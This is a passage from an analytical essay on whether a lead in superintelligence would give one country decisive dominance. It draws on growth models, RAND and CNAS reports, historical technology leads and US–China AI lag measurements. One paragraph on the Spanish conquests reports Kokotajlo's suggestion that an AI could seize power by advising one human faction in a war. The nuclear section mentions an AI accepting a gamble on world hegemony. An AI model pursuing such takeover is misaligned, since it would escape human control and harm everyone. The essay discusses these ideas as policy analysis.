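If the larger economy starts out growing at 3% a year, its output becomes infinite in the model after about 33 years. The ratio of its output to the smaller economy's takes 30 years to rise from 2 to 11, and three more to reach 101. By then the larger economy produces 99% of the total, while the smaller one has not quite doubled in size.

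This result disappears if both countries use every new technology, whichever of them invented it, and if each country's growth rate depends on the output of the whole world. The two countries then always grow at the same rate, and the ratio stays at 2 even as their growth accelerates. This is also only an illustration, and real economies would fall somewhere between the two cases. But it shows that accelerating growth lets one country dominate only if the leader's growth depends mainly on what happens inside its own borders.

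Davidson estimates that output would also have to double every couple of years before one country could come to produce the vast majority of it. He finds it plausible that technology at its limits would let output double in weeks.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Taken literally, the hyperbolic equation predicts that the largest economy outgrows all the others. The first of four objections Davidson considers is that countries that trade extensively grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, the remaining 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. He concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. It could then stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them, so it could refuse any deal that threatened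 its lead.

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass half of world output because of its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he writes that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Eight times the current American share of 25% would be 200%, so his figure makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73%. This step assumes much of what Davidson is trying to show, since a country that goes from a quarter of world output to nearly three quarters has already done much of the outgrowing. The hyperbolic equation can't explain that rise, because under it a country with a quarter of world output falls further behind the rest of the world combined. An alliance between the United States and its allies doesn't need this step, because together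 they already produce more than half of world output, but they would have to stay together.

The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson is not convinced, because a country whose output doubles every year, or even every week, would soon make up the output it lost by ending trade. In his example, a United States with over half of world output suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The United States still has over half, and goes on to outgrow the rest. It could also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to negotiate a better deal.

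His example depends on every country losing the same share of its output. If the United States started with 60% of world output and shrank to a third of its size while the others shrank only to two thirds of theirs, it would have 43% and would no longer be on course to outgrow them. The leader would lose least by decoupling once growth is very fast, but the longer it waits, the more of its technology other countries will have copied.

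The objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries can copy the leader. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy what others had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century. As a recent example from AI, he cites OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing how performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer. The graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train their models on the output of any model whose developer sells access to it, and buyers can take apart chips, phones and robots.

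He also explains why the leader's own companies would spread its technology. If the United States had abundant AI labour, that labour would be worth most when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and human workers, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. In his example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build advanced robots, which then build the next generation there. If several American companies compete for the business, the German firms might even keep most of the profit.

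Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose much revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors. American output would be smaller in absolute terms, but its share of world output would later be larger. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to making other democracies, and themselves, poorer for the sake of dominance. He sees two situations in which a government might do it anyway. In the first, a small group stages a coup and uses obedient AI to run the state and much of the economy. In the second, which he considers more probable, the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

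In reply to this objection, Davidson himself asks whether American firms might buy up most of the world's physical capital, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy it. But even if an American firm owned a factory in Germany, the German government could still tax or seize it. A defender of the DSA premise can also repeat that copying may speed up less than innovation, in which case a copied robot could be obsolete before it was finished. As with AI research, this assumes that the follower lacks comparable AI, and secrecy about robots would not be enough to stop it from acquiring that AI.

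The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a precedent. If 100 people each control 1% of world output, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts this would stop them. They might take the risk, as plotters do in a coup, or use AI to make binding commitments. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

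He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether the country would make that effort or how well it would work, and he remains "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would stop the United States or a bloc it led from reaching 90% of world output. Reaching superintelligence first would therefore not be enough, because the leader would also have to give up much of its trade for long enough to outgrow the others, while they could see what it was doing.

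### Resources in space

Even a very large economic lead could be temporary. Ord's account of growth that levels off implies that followers catch up once the leader approaches the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody yet controls, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that captured all of the sun's energy could increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

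Suppose the United States has reached 90% of world output because of its better technology. Without new resources, it would eventually stop growing, and its share would fall as others caught up. But if countries took the solar system's resources in proportion to their output, the United States would take 90% of them while it was ahead and keep that share even after everyone had the same technology.

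Davidson is less sure that a country could use space to become dominant in the first place, though he finds it plausible. A country with 60% of world output would have to take far more than 60% of the resources in space. Other countries that foresaw this would try to prevent it, though the leader might reassure them by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty. The first country to arrive may also have large advantages.

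The space argument therefore adds most to Davidson's case when a country is already far ahead. It also works only if the leader can hold what it has claimed. A rival that later acquired equally good spacecraft and weapons, though fewer of them, might contest a claim to nine tenths of the solar system.

### What a lead of months is worth

The worked example gives one economy a head start in size, whereas the race argument usually concerns a head start in time. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, with one four months behind the other. At today's doubling time of about 30 years, the leader is less than 1% larger. Once both have grown at a faster rate for at least four months, the leader is 26% larger if output doubles every year, 16 times larger if it doubles every month, and roughly 400 times larger if it doubles every two weeks. A lead of months can make a country economically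 dominant only if its economy doubles several times in that time.

Davidson estimates that physical capital such as machines and factories would double about once a year after AGI. He uses doubling times to test whether even a single company could outgrow the world. Such a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world owns, about $400 trillion, before a competitor caught up. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion. Davidson doubts that capital would double monthly immediately after AGI. In a later addition, he calls this more plausible if the company's AI has first been through an intelligence explosion in software. He also notes that governments would have strong reasons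 to step in.

Even annual doubling would be extraordinary, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a study for RAND, gives figures closer to ordinary economics. It simulates growth from 2025 to 2045 in a model of an advanced economy, based mainly on American data. In its main result, AI agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth.

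With that figure, Sytsma compares two futures for the same economy, not two countries. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI can also replace workers and researchers entirely, and the economy can make more of it by buying computing power. Both start from the same output, population and technology. The results below come from 1,000 simulations with different assumptions.

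| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | slightly below 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

A few extreme simulations pull the averages up, and the median gap between Agent World and Tool World is only 2.6 points. In about 2% of simulations, Agent World's economy grows more slowly.

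The results can still give a rough idea of what would happen if one country had agents and all the others had only tools. At the median growth rates, the ratio of the leader's output to the others' would rise by a factor of about 1.65 in 20 years, so a country that began with 25% of world output would end with about 35%. With the average ratio of 3.55 instead, it would end with 54%, just past Davidson's threshold. But both figures assume that the other countries go without agents for all 20 years. At the average growth rates, a country that got agents one year late would be only about 4% behind.

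Sytsma meant Agent World as an upper bound. He assumes that AI agents are safe, can do any human work, and cause no economic disruption as they spread. But his growth rates are far below those Davidson's argument requires. Output growing at 5.8% a year takes about 12 years to double.

In some runs of the simulation, however, agents add more than 10 percentage points a year to growth. When agents make up over 90% of researchers, the advantage exceeds 15 points a year by 2045, whereas shares of 10 to 50% bring only marginal gains. Growth might therefore look unremarkable for years before it takes off. The most important result also depends on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support, which nobody knows. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and calls his range "highly speculative".

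His estimates also give a country a reason to hurry even without rivals. Reaching Agent World a year sooner could be worth about 60% of a year's output, though this figure is very uncertain. But he also calculates that restricting AI to tools until 2045 would be worthwhile if the benefits, such as greater safety, equaled 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output.

### Whether an economic lead compounds

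In a second RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) does compare rivals. He models a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, and asks when a temporary head start keeps growing after its original cause has gone. He tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have, such as chips and data centres.

An intelligence explosion is the simplest way for the lead to grow. If better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, the quality gap widens by itself. But the lead can also grow when copying is the stronger force. If wide use of AI produces data that improve it, and better AI is then more widely used, the two gaps feed each other. When hardware is plentiful, they keep growing if

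effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > rate at which the quality gap closes × rate at which the gap in use closes.

If each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lead grows if each effect on the left is 0.3, since their product is 0.09, but fades if each is 0.1, since the product is then 0.01. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI, learns from it and earns still more.

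He ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of assumptions. In 20 to 24% of them, depending on the scenario, the two sides tended back towards parity. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income became 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead kept growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the sides converged. When investment could respond quickly, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62%.

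These percentages support the DSA premise less strongly than they first appear to, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. They are not probabilities, and he does not offer them as forecasts. He drew the number that governs how the quality gap affects its own growth uniformly from −0.30 to +0.50, where a positive value means an intelligence explosion that benefits the leader more than the follower. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 62% of the simulations assume such an explosion, which is the point in dispute. Of the remaining simulations, somewhat more than half converge. Among the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96% include an intelligence explosion.

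To set the top of the range, Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up remains as a lasting gap after copying. Both assumptions could be wrong if the follower automates its research a few months later. He also assumed that catching up is equally hard however far behind the follower is, although a country that is further behind has more to copy. He acknowledges that a model that allowed for this would diverge less often, and that some gaps that grow without limit in his model would instead level off, though at a very large size.

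The simulations also suggest that an economic DSA would take much longer than the months in Aschenbrenner's boldest claim. Sytsma's shorter article of the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion, though some runs take only three. Without one, the median is about 14.5 years. Rivals would have years to respond, but might have to act early. Sytsma simulated a follower that starts obstructing the leader's research and hardware supply once the leader is five times richer. The strongest obstruction prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

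Sytsma concludes that a country might gain a lasting economic advantage by using AI more widely and building more infrastructure, even if another country had better models. He points to China's record of building and deploying on a large scale. His simulations give this possibility limited support, since only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion. Still, the possibility weakens the case for a race to superintelligence, because the DSA premise assumes that the first country to get there will also have the economy that outgrows the rest.

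### From economic output to power

All these models measure income. A country with a hundred times its rival's income could surely build a far larger army, but whether that would overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent is a separate question. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would change the balance of power between the United States and China. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that has AGI must find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this may sometimes be unworkable.

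CNAS proposes five mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power. Economic growth and greater productive capacity are only the first. A state could also gain influence over the information people see worldwide, or acquire new military capabilities. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control could leave the leader worse off than a more cautious country. The last mechanism is the political effect of these changes at home and abroad. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society because it fears a loss of social cohesion, which could make a country harder to govern even as its output rose. Growth models leave out such effects. Sytsma, for example, assumes that AI stays under control and does not include political responses.

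The CNAS analysis concerns AGI, and someone who expects superintelligence soon afterwards could reply that a much more capable system would remove many of these obstacles. CNAS also calls its analysis informed speculation and doesn't estimate how likely each mechanism is. But anyone who forecasts dominance through growth still has to explain how the leader would overcome the problems it identifies, including how to avoid losing through politics or accidents what it gained in output.

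CNAS also treats sole possession of AGI as one of several possible phases. It considers the choices each government faces while both pursue AGI, when one is about to reach it, when only one has it, and when both do. It says these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. It also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country that came second could still catch up.

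## Historical cases of large technological leads

People who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate cite wars that the better-armed side won with almost no losses. Sceptics cite the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and the decades that armed forces took to make full use of electricity.

### The Spanish conquests

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with 168 men. Both had steel weapons, horses and guns, which their opponents lacked. Such a lead is hard to express in years. The Americas were arguably thousands of years behind in metalworking,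 but the Spaniards' guns were few and slow to reload, and in 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men.

Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan with an army in which native allies, especially from the rival state of Tlaxcala, outnumbered Spaniards many times over. By then smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new emperor. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war had split the Inca empire. Much of what we know about these campaigns comes from the conquerors, who had reasons to shape the story. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that they presented an exploitative project as a just war.

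In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, members argued over whether the Spaniards had a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that a few hundred men could hardly have defeated millions, twice, without one. Another objected that they had relied on taking leaders hostage and on diseases they spread by accident, and a third that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion some years later, answered that an AI could use allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This answer works better for an AI acting on its own behalf than for a state. A superpower trying to dominate the others would need factions inside rivals such as China or Russia to take its side, and third countries might prefer to unite against it.

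The larger disagreement is about disease. Some argue that epidemics had broken these societies before the Spaniards defeated them. Others reply that even if only a tenth of the population had survived, they would have outnumbered the invaders by at least a thousand to one. But a state that loses most of its people also loses commanders and officials, so it may lose a much larger share of its power than of its population. The usual estimate that nine-tenths of the population died also covers most of a century, while Cortés won within two years.

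The Portuguese in Asia are a useful comparison because they fought people who had guns and were used to the same diseases. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, each with one or two thousand men. So a small force with better ships could beat much larger states that no epidemic had weakened. But Portugal won only harbours and a share of the sea trade. It failed to take Aden in 1513 and never ruled the Indian interior.

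The Spaniards did worse against opponents who had time to copy them. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses within a few decades and kept their independence until the 19th century. Cortés defeated the Aztecs before they could do anything similar. The comparison with superintelligence therefore fits best if the follower has no comparable AI and cannot get it in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors specify "sole possession", but a rival seven months behind would soon end it.

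### The Gulf War

The Gulf War of 1991 is closer to the kind of war the United States and China might fight. Aschenbrenner's casualty figures are striking partly because the Iraqis had plenty of time to dig in. According to Situational Awareness, attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, and the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

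The coalition had advantages besides technology. It had five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. Iraq had recently fought Iran for eight years and had no ally willing to help. Its troops fought badly. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the coalition's weapons were so effective because Iraqi units made mistakes that exposed them, such as building poor defensive positions and failing to post adequate guards. He points out that US Marines with much older tanks also suffered few losses. If he is right, a coalition with the same technology would have suffered heavier losses in defeating a more skilful army.

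The victory freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein's government in power for another 12 years. When the United States overthrew it in 2003, the invasion took about three weeks. The occupation that followed lasted more than eight years, and nearly 4,500 American service members died in it, even though the insurgents were far worse armed than Iraq's army had been. A state with superintelligence might run an occupation much better by using machines as police and soldiers, but an overwhelming victory in battle is not evidence that it could.

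The coalition had also turned its technological lead into usable forces before the war began. American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, the F-117 stealth aircraft had been in service since 1983, and crews had trained with their equipment for years. A lead of one to three years on superintelligence would be as decisive only if the leader had time to field its new weapons and train crews to use them.

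### Leads among the great powers

Kokotajlo tries to show more generally that a 30-year technological lead is enough. He uses chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have outranked the entire world of 30 years earlier by at least that much, and gives the example of Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. He adds that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that a fighter aircraft facing planes 30 years older could shoot them down until it ran out of ammunition.

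Kokotajlo admits he is no historian, but his claim about a 30-year technological lead is plausible. It has not been tested, because Germany in 1939 faced opponents with 1939 technology, and no industrial power has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo concedes this and says that the few leading nations kept each other in check. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

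He replied that whole economies leak much more knowledge than AI projects do. A laboratory can keep a training method secret among a few hundred people, whereas thousands of mill owners and mechanics knew how a spinning machine worked. On this basis he put the chance that a single AI project could gain a DSA at 30% or more, even if progress were only a faster version of the Industrial Revolution. But a project that wants to dominate militarily has to use its secrets to build weapons and factories, which requires many more people and gives it much more to hide.

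Kokotajlo also mentions the Dreadnought, a British battleship so much better than earlier ones that it made them obsolete. The Royal Navy commissioned it in December 1906, nearly three years before Germany commissioned its first equivalent in October 1909. But new technology can also wipe out the leader's accumulated advantage. The Dreadnought made most of Britain's own older battleships obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete from closer to a level start.

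### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, the United States alone had the most powerful weapon yet made, and this was widely known. That lead was about seven times as long as the current US lead over China in AI, which is roughly seven months. Nuclear deterrence was also not yet an established practice.

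Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats the US nuclear monopoly as the model for a decisive strategic advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, while it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The essay accepts his reasoning that the United States could either strike and "automatically win" or give up its advantage and endure the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, also proposed preventive nuclear strikes, and that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

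A US nuclear strike in 1947 would probably not have won automatically. According to declassified US figures, the stockpile was two bombs in 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in 1949. Crews stored the early bombs in parts and needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. The scientist Christopher Chyba similarly argues that aircraft carriers changed naval war only once navies had built enough of them and learned to use them properly.

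Participants in the Katja Grace reading group disagreed about what an American attack on the Soviet Union would have achieved. One suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and replaced its bombs while the enemy was still disorganised. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still recovered. It also had good air defences, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

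In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously impair its army's ability to advance into Western Europe. The United States therefore probably didn't have a decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defines it, at any point in its nuclear monopoly, though it might have gained one if the monopoly had lasted a few more years.

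The United States rejected preventive war only partly because of military weakness. The country had just demobilised, its allies in Europe would have borne the Soviet response, and many Americans found the idea repugnant. President Truman publicly dismissed preventive war in 1950 as a weapon of dictators. The government also overestimated how long its lead would last, and a state that does so may see no reason to use its lead. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

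Threats did not bring dominance either. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The bomb may have deterred something worse, such as an invasion of Western Europe, but nobody can show that Stalin intended one.

The atomic monopoly differs from a lead in superintelligence in two ways that favour the DSA premise. One member of the reading group argued that a cautious government would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI that cared only about the expected result might accept it. A ruthless dictator might also accept it. More importantly, having the atomic bomb did not make the next weapon easier to invent, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way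 to fast-track all future military innovation". Four years alone with superintelligence could therefore be worth far more than four years alone with the bomb.

### Espionage and the length of a lead

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), and the first Soviet bomb closely copied its plutonium design. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union still took four more years to build the bomb, and concludes that a leading project can stay well ahead even when its secrets leak.

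The Soviet Union could not build an atomic bomb until it had uranium and an industry to turn it into plutonium. It started its first production reactor in June 1948 and tested a bomb 14 months later. Spies could shorten the design work, but the country still had to build its own reactors. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a set of numbers that a thief can copy, and a country that already has enough advanced chips can start running the copy at once. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would stop the most capable state attackers. They put AI companies at level two or three and expect that reaching level four or five will take much more than a few months of quick fixes. The Soviet case therefore probably overstates how long a lead in AI would survive theft. It could understate it if the follower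 were very short of chips, because chips would then limit its progress as uranium limited the Soviet Union's.

The 49-month lag was also unusually long. Bostrom includes a table of technology races in *Superintelligence*, and the dates of five Cold War races of this kind show how much the lag can vary:

| Capability | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
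| Thermonuclear explosion | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of 1953 was a less powerful design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States. The first American in space made a 15-minute suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until ten months after Yuri Gagarin. The same problem will arise with superintelligence, since two countries may reach the same benchmark within weeks of each other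 while one remains far behind at the tasks that matter for war.

In all five races, the second country was already working on the technology when the first succeeded. It usually succeeded between a few months and five years later, and none of these leads let one superpower dominate the other. A lag of several months in AI would be ordinary, but the leader might make an unprecedented amount of progress in that time.

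### Electricity and military power

Most of these examples concern a single weapon or machine. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021; journal version 2023) argue that AI has more in common with electricity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has many uses, and delivers its full benefit only once other technologies and habits have changed to suit it. A factory that merely replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor.

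Ding and Dafoe use the economic research to explain how such technologies change military power. They expect the effects to come late, through many modest applications and more productive industry. They also propose an "industrial dependency hypothesis", which holds that armed forces with a strong civilian industry in the technology to draw on benefit most.

They test this on one case, the electrification of armed forces from the late 19th century to the world wars. Their evidence includes engineering journals of the time and the writings of Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor. They compare electrification with the submarine, which was at least as disruptive in war but had few other uses. The same navies adopted both in the same period, so if the two spread differently, the reason is probably the technology rather than the navies.

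Navies and armies first used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs and firing guns, and later for radio, jamming and codebreaking. Magazine writers had instead predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies. By the First World War ships could hardly operate without radio, though even Fiske had written in 1904 that it had "no military usefulness whatever".

The effect on industry was at least as large. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war began in 1914, and its factories were producing 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Cheap electricity was one of several causes of that increase, and some economists question how much electrification raised productivity overall.

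The delays were long, though they varied a good deal:

| Application | Introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1904–05, by Russia and Japan | 1914 |
| Radio, aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938, in Germany |
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | early 1870s | First World War | half the battle fleet by 1914 |

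The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it. Senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority, because a captain at sea would have to take orders from land. Skilled people were also scarce, and Fiske complained that sailors who became good electricians left for civilian jobs.

Russia illustrates the industrial dependency hypothesis, because early success with one military use of electricity did not give it the industry and engineers it needed for the others. Its navy pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910, and it never exploited military electrification as fully as Britain did.

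A single case can illustrate a theory better than it can confirm it, and the contrast in speed is weaker than Ding and Dafoe suggest. Large submarine fleets appeared 13 years after the first modern submarine in 1900, and the British navy needed only a year longer than that for radio. Their longest delay is for the army's electrically powered miniguns, which became common only in the 1960s. But General Electric developed them in the 1950s, so the army could not have adopted them much sooner. There is much better evidence that broad electrification took decades than that every important use of electricity did.

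### Adoption against invention

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, extends the argument from armies to nations. Ding thinks a country's rise depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than on inventing and dominating the newest industries, as the usual account holds. Spreading the technology requires training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Around 1900 Germany led in advanced chemistry, but American firms spread machine tools and mass production more widely, and the United States became the leading economic power. Japan's strength in electronics led many people in the 1980s to expect it to overtake the United States, but American businesses made more use of computers and the United States stayed ahead.

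If this holds for AI, the country that first builds a superintelligent system gains less than the one that first puts such systems to work everywhere, and these may be different countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Ding and Dafoe's article to make this point, arguing that military strength still requires large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics could prevent an AI leader from manufacturing them fast enough.

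Ding and Dafoe expect the slow adoption of general-purpose technologies to favour countries with a strong industrial base, possibly for a long time. This counts against sudden dominance by the first inventor but is consistent with the gradual economic divergence that Sytsma simulated. The political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz have suggested instead that these technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards because private companies drive them, though Horowitz also describes ways in which AI might not spread quickly.

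People who believe the DSA premise have a good reply: superintelligence could automate adoption itself. Unlike electricity, it could train workers and redesign factories. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated engineers, and robot factories that build more robot factories. Superintelligence would relieve the shortage of skilled people that Fiske complained about, and it could invent many of the complementary technologies.

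The British navy took 14 years to adopt radio and 40 to adopt electric gunnery. To fit within a four-month lead, adoption would have to be 42 times faster for radio and about 120 times faster for gunnery. These delays occurred in peacetime, and governments move faster when they are afraid, as British aircraft production showed over four years of total war. But intelligence alone cannot remove every cause of delay. Machines take time to build, and officers may resist an AI system that takes over their decisions, perhaps with more reason than the captains who disliked radio.

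Aschenbrenner's other answer is that merely possessing the first superintelligences might be enough "even before being broadly deployed", because they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking or design a few devastating weapons. The history of electricity is weak evidence against this, because electricity is a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe themselves distinguish such technologies from narrow inventions like nuclear weapons, which need far less change in the rest of the economy. If superintelligence quickly invented a narrow weapon that worked, the relevant precedent would be the atomic bomb, and the leader would have to make enough of the weapons to win.

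### How much selected cases can prove

Each side chose its cases because of how they ended. A better test would list every occasion when one state had a large technological lead over another and count how many ended in conquest. The list would have to include Japan, which was far behind in industry and naval power when American steam warships arrived in 1853, but adopted foreign technology, stayed independent, and defeated Russia in 1905. It would also include the many states that European empires conquered in the nineteenth century. Without such a count, we can't use these cases to estimate how likely a large lead is to end in conquest. Even a full count would include no case in which the state that was behind had nuclear weapons, or in which the leading state's technology could itself invent further technology.

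A single example can still refute a general claim. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests refute the idea that a conqueror must start with more resources than everyone it defeats, and the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 refutes the idea that sole possession of the most powerful weapon automatically brings dominance. People on each side of the debate sometimes argue as though one of these ideas were obvious.

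The decisive leads also differed in kind from the others. The Aztecs lacked a whole family of technologies, and Iraq faced weapons that the coalition had spent decades building and practising with. Germany in 1906 and the Soviet Union in 1945 had the scientists and industry to follow within a few years, and China's position in AI today looks more like theirs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related distinction with an imaginary scale of AI capability. Very advanced AI might give its owner a DSA over a country with today's AI but not over one a single level behind. For a DSA, a leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15.

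## Measurements: how long AI leads last and how fast AI is adopted

The United States and China are now close in AI capability. Most published measurements put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The figures vary because evaluators compare different models, set them different tasks, and use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

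### The measured gaps

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

The four-month figure that Epoch AI published in May 2026 is the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behind closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. It is only a rough guide because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed and OpenAI has released an open-weight model.

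To calculate the lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. This rule favours the follower. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. That is above GPT-5, from August 2025, which scores 150.0, but below Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, which scores 153.5. On the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

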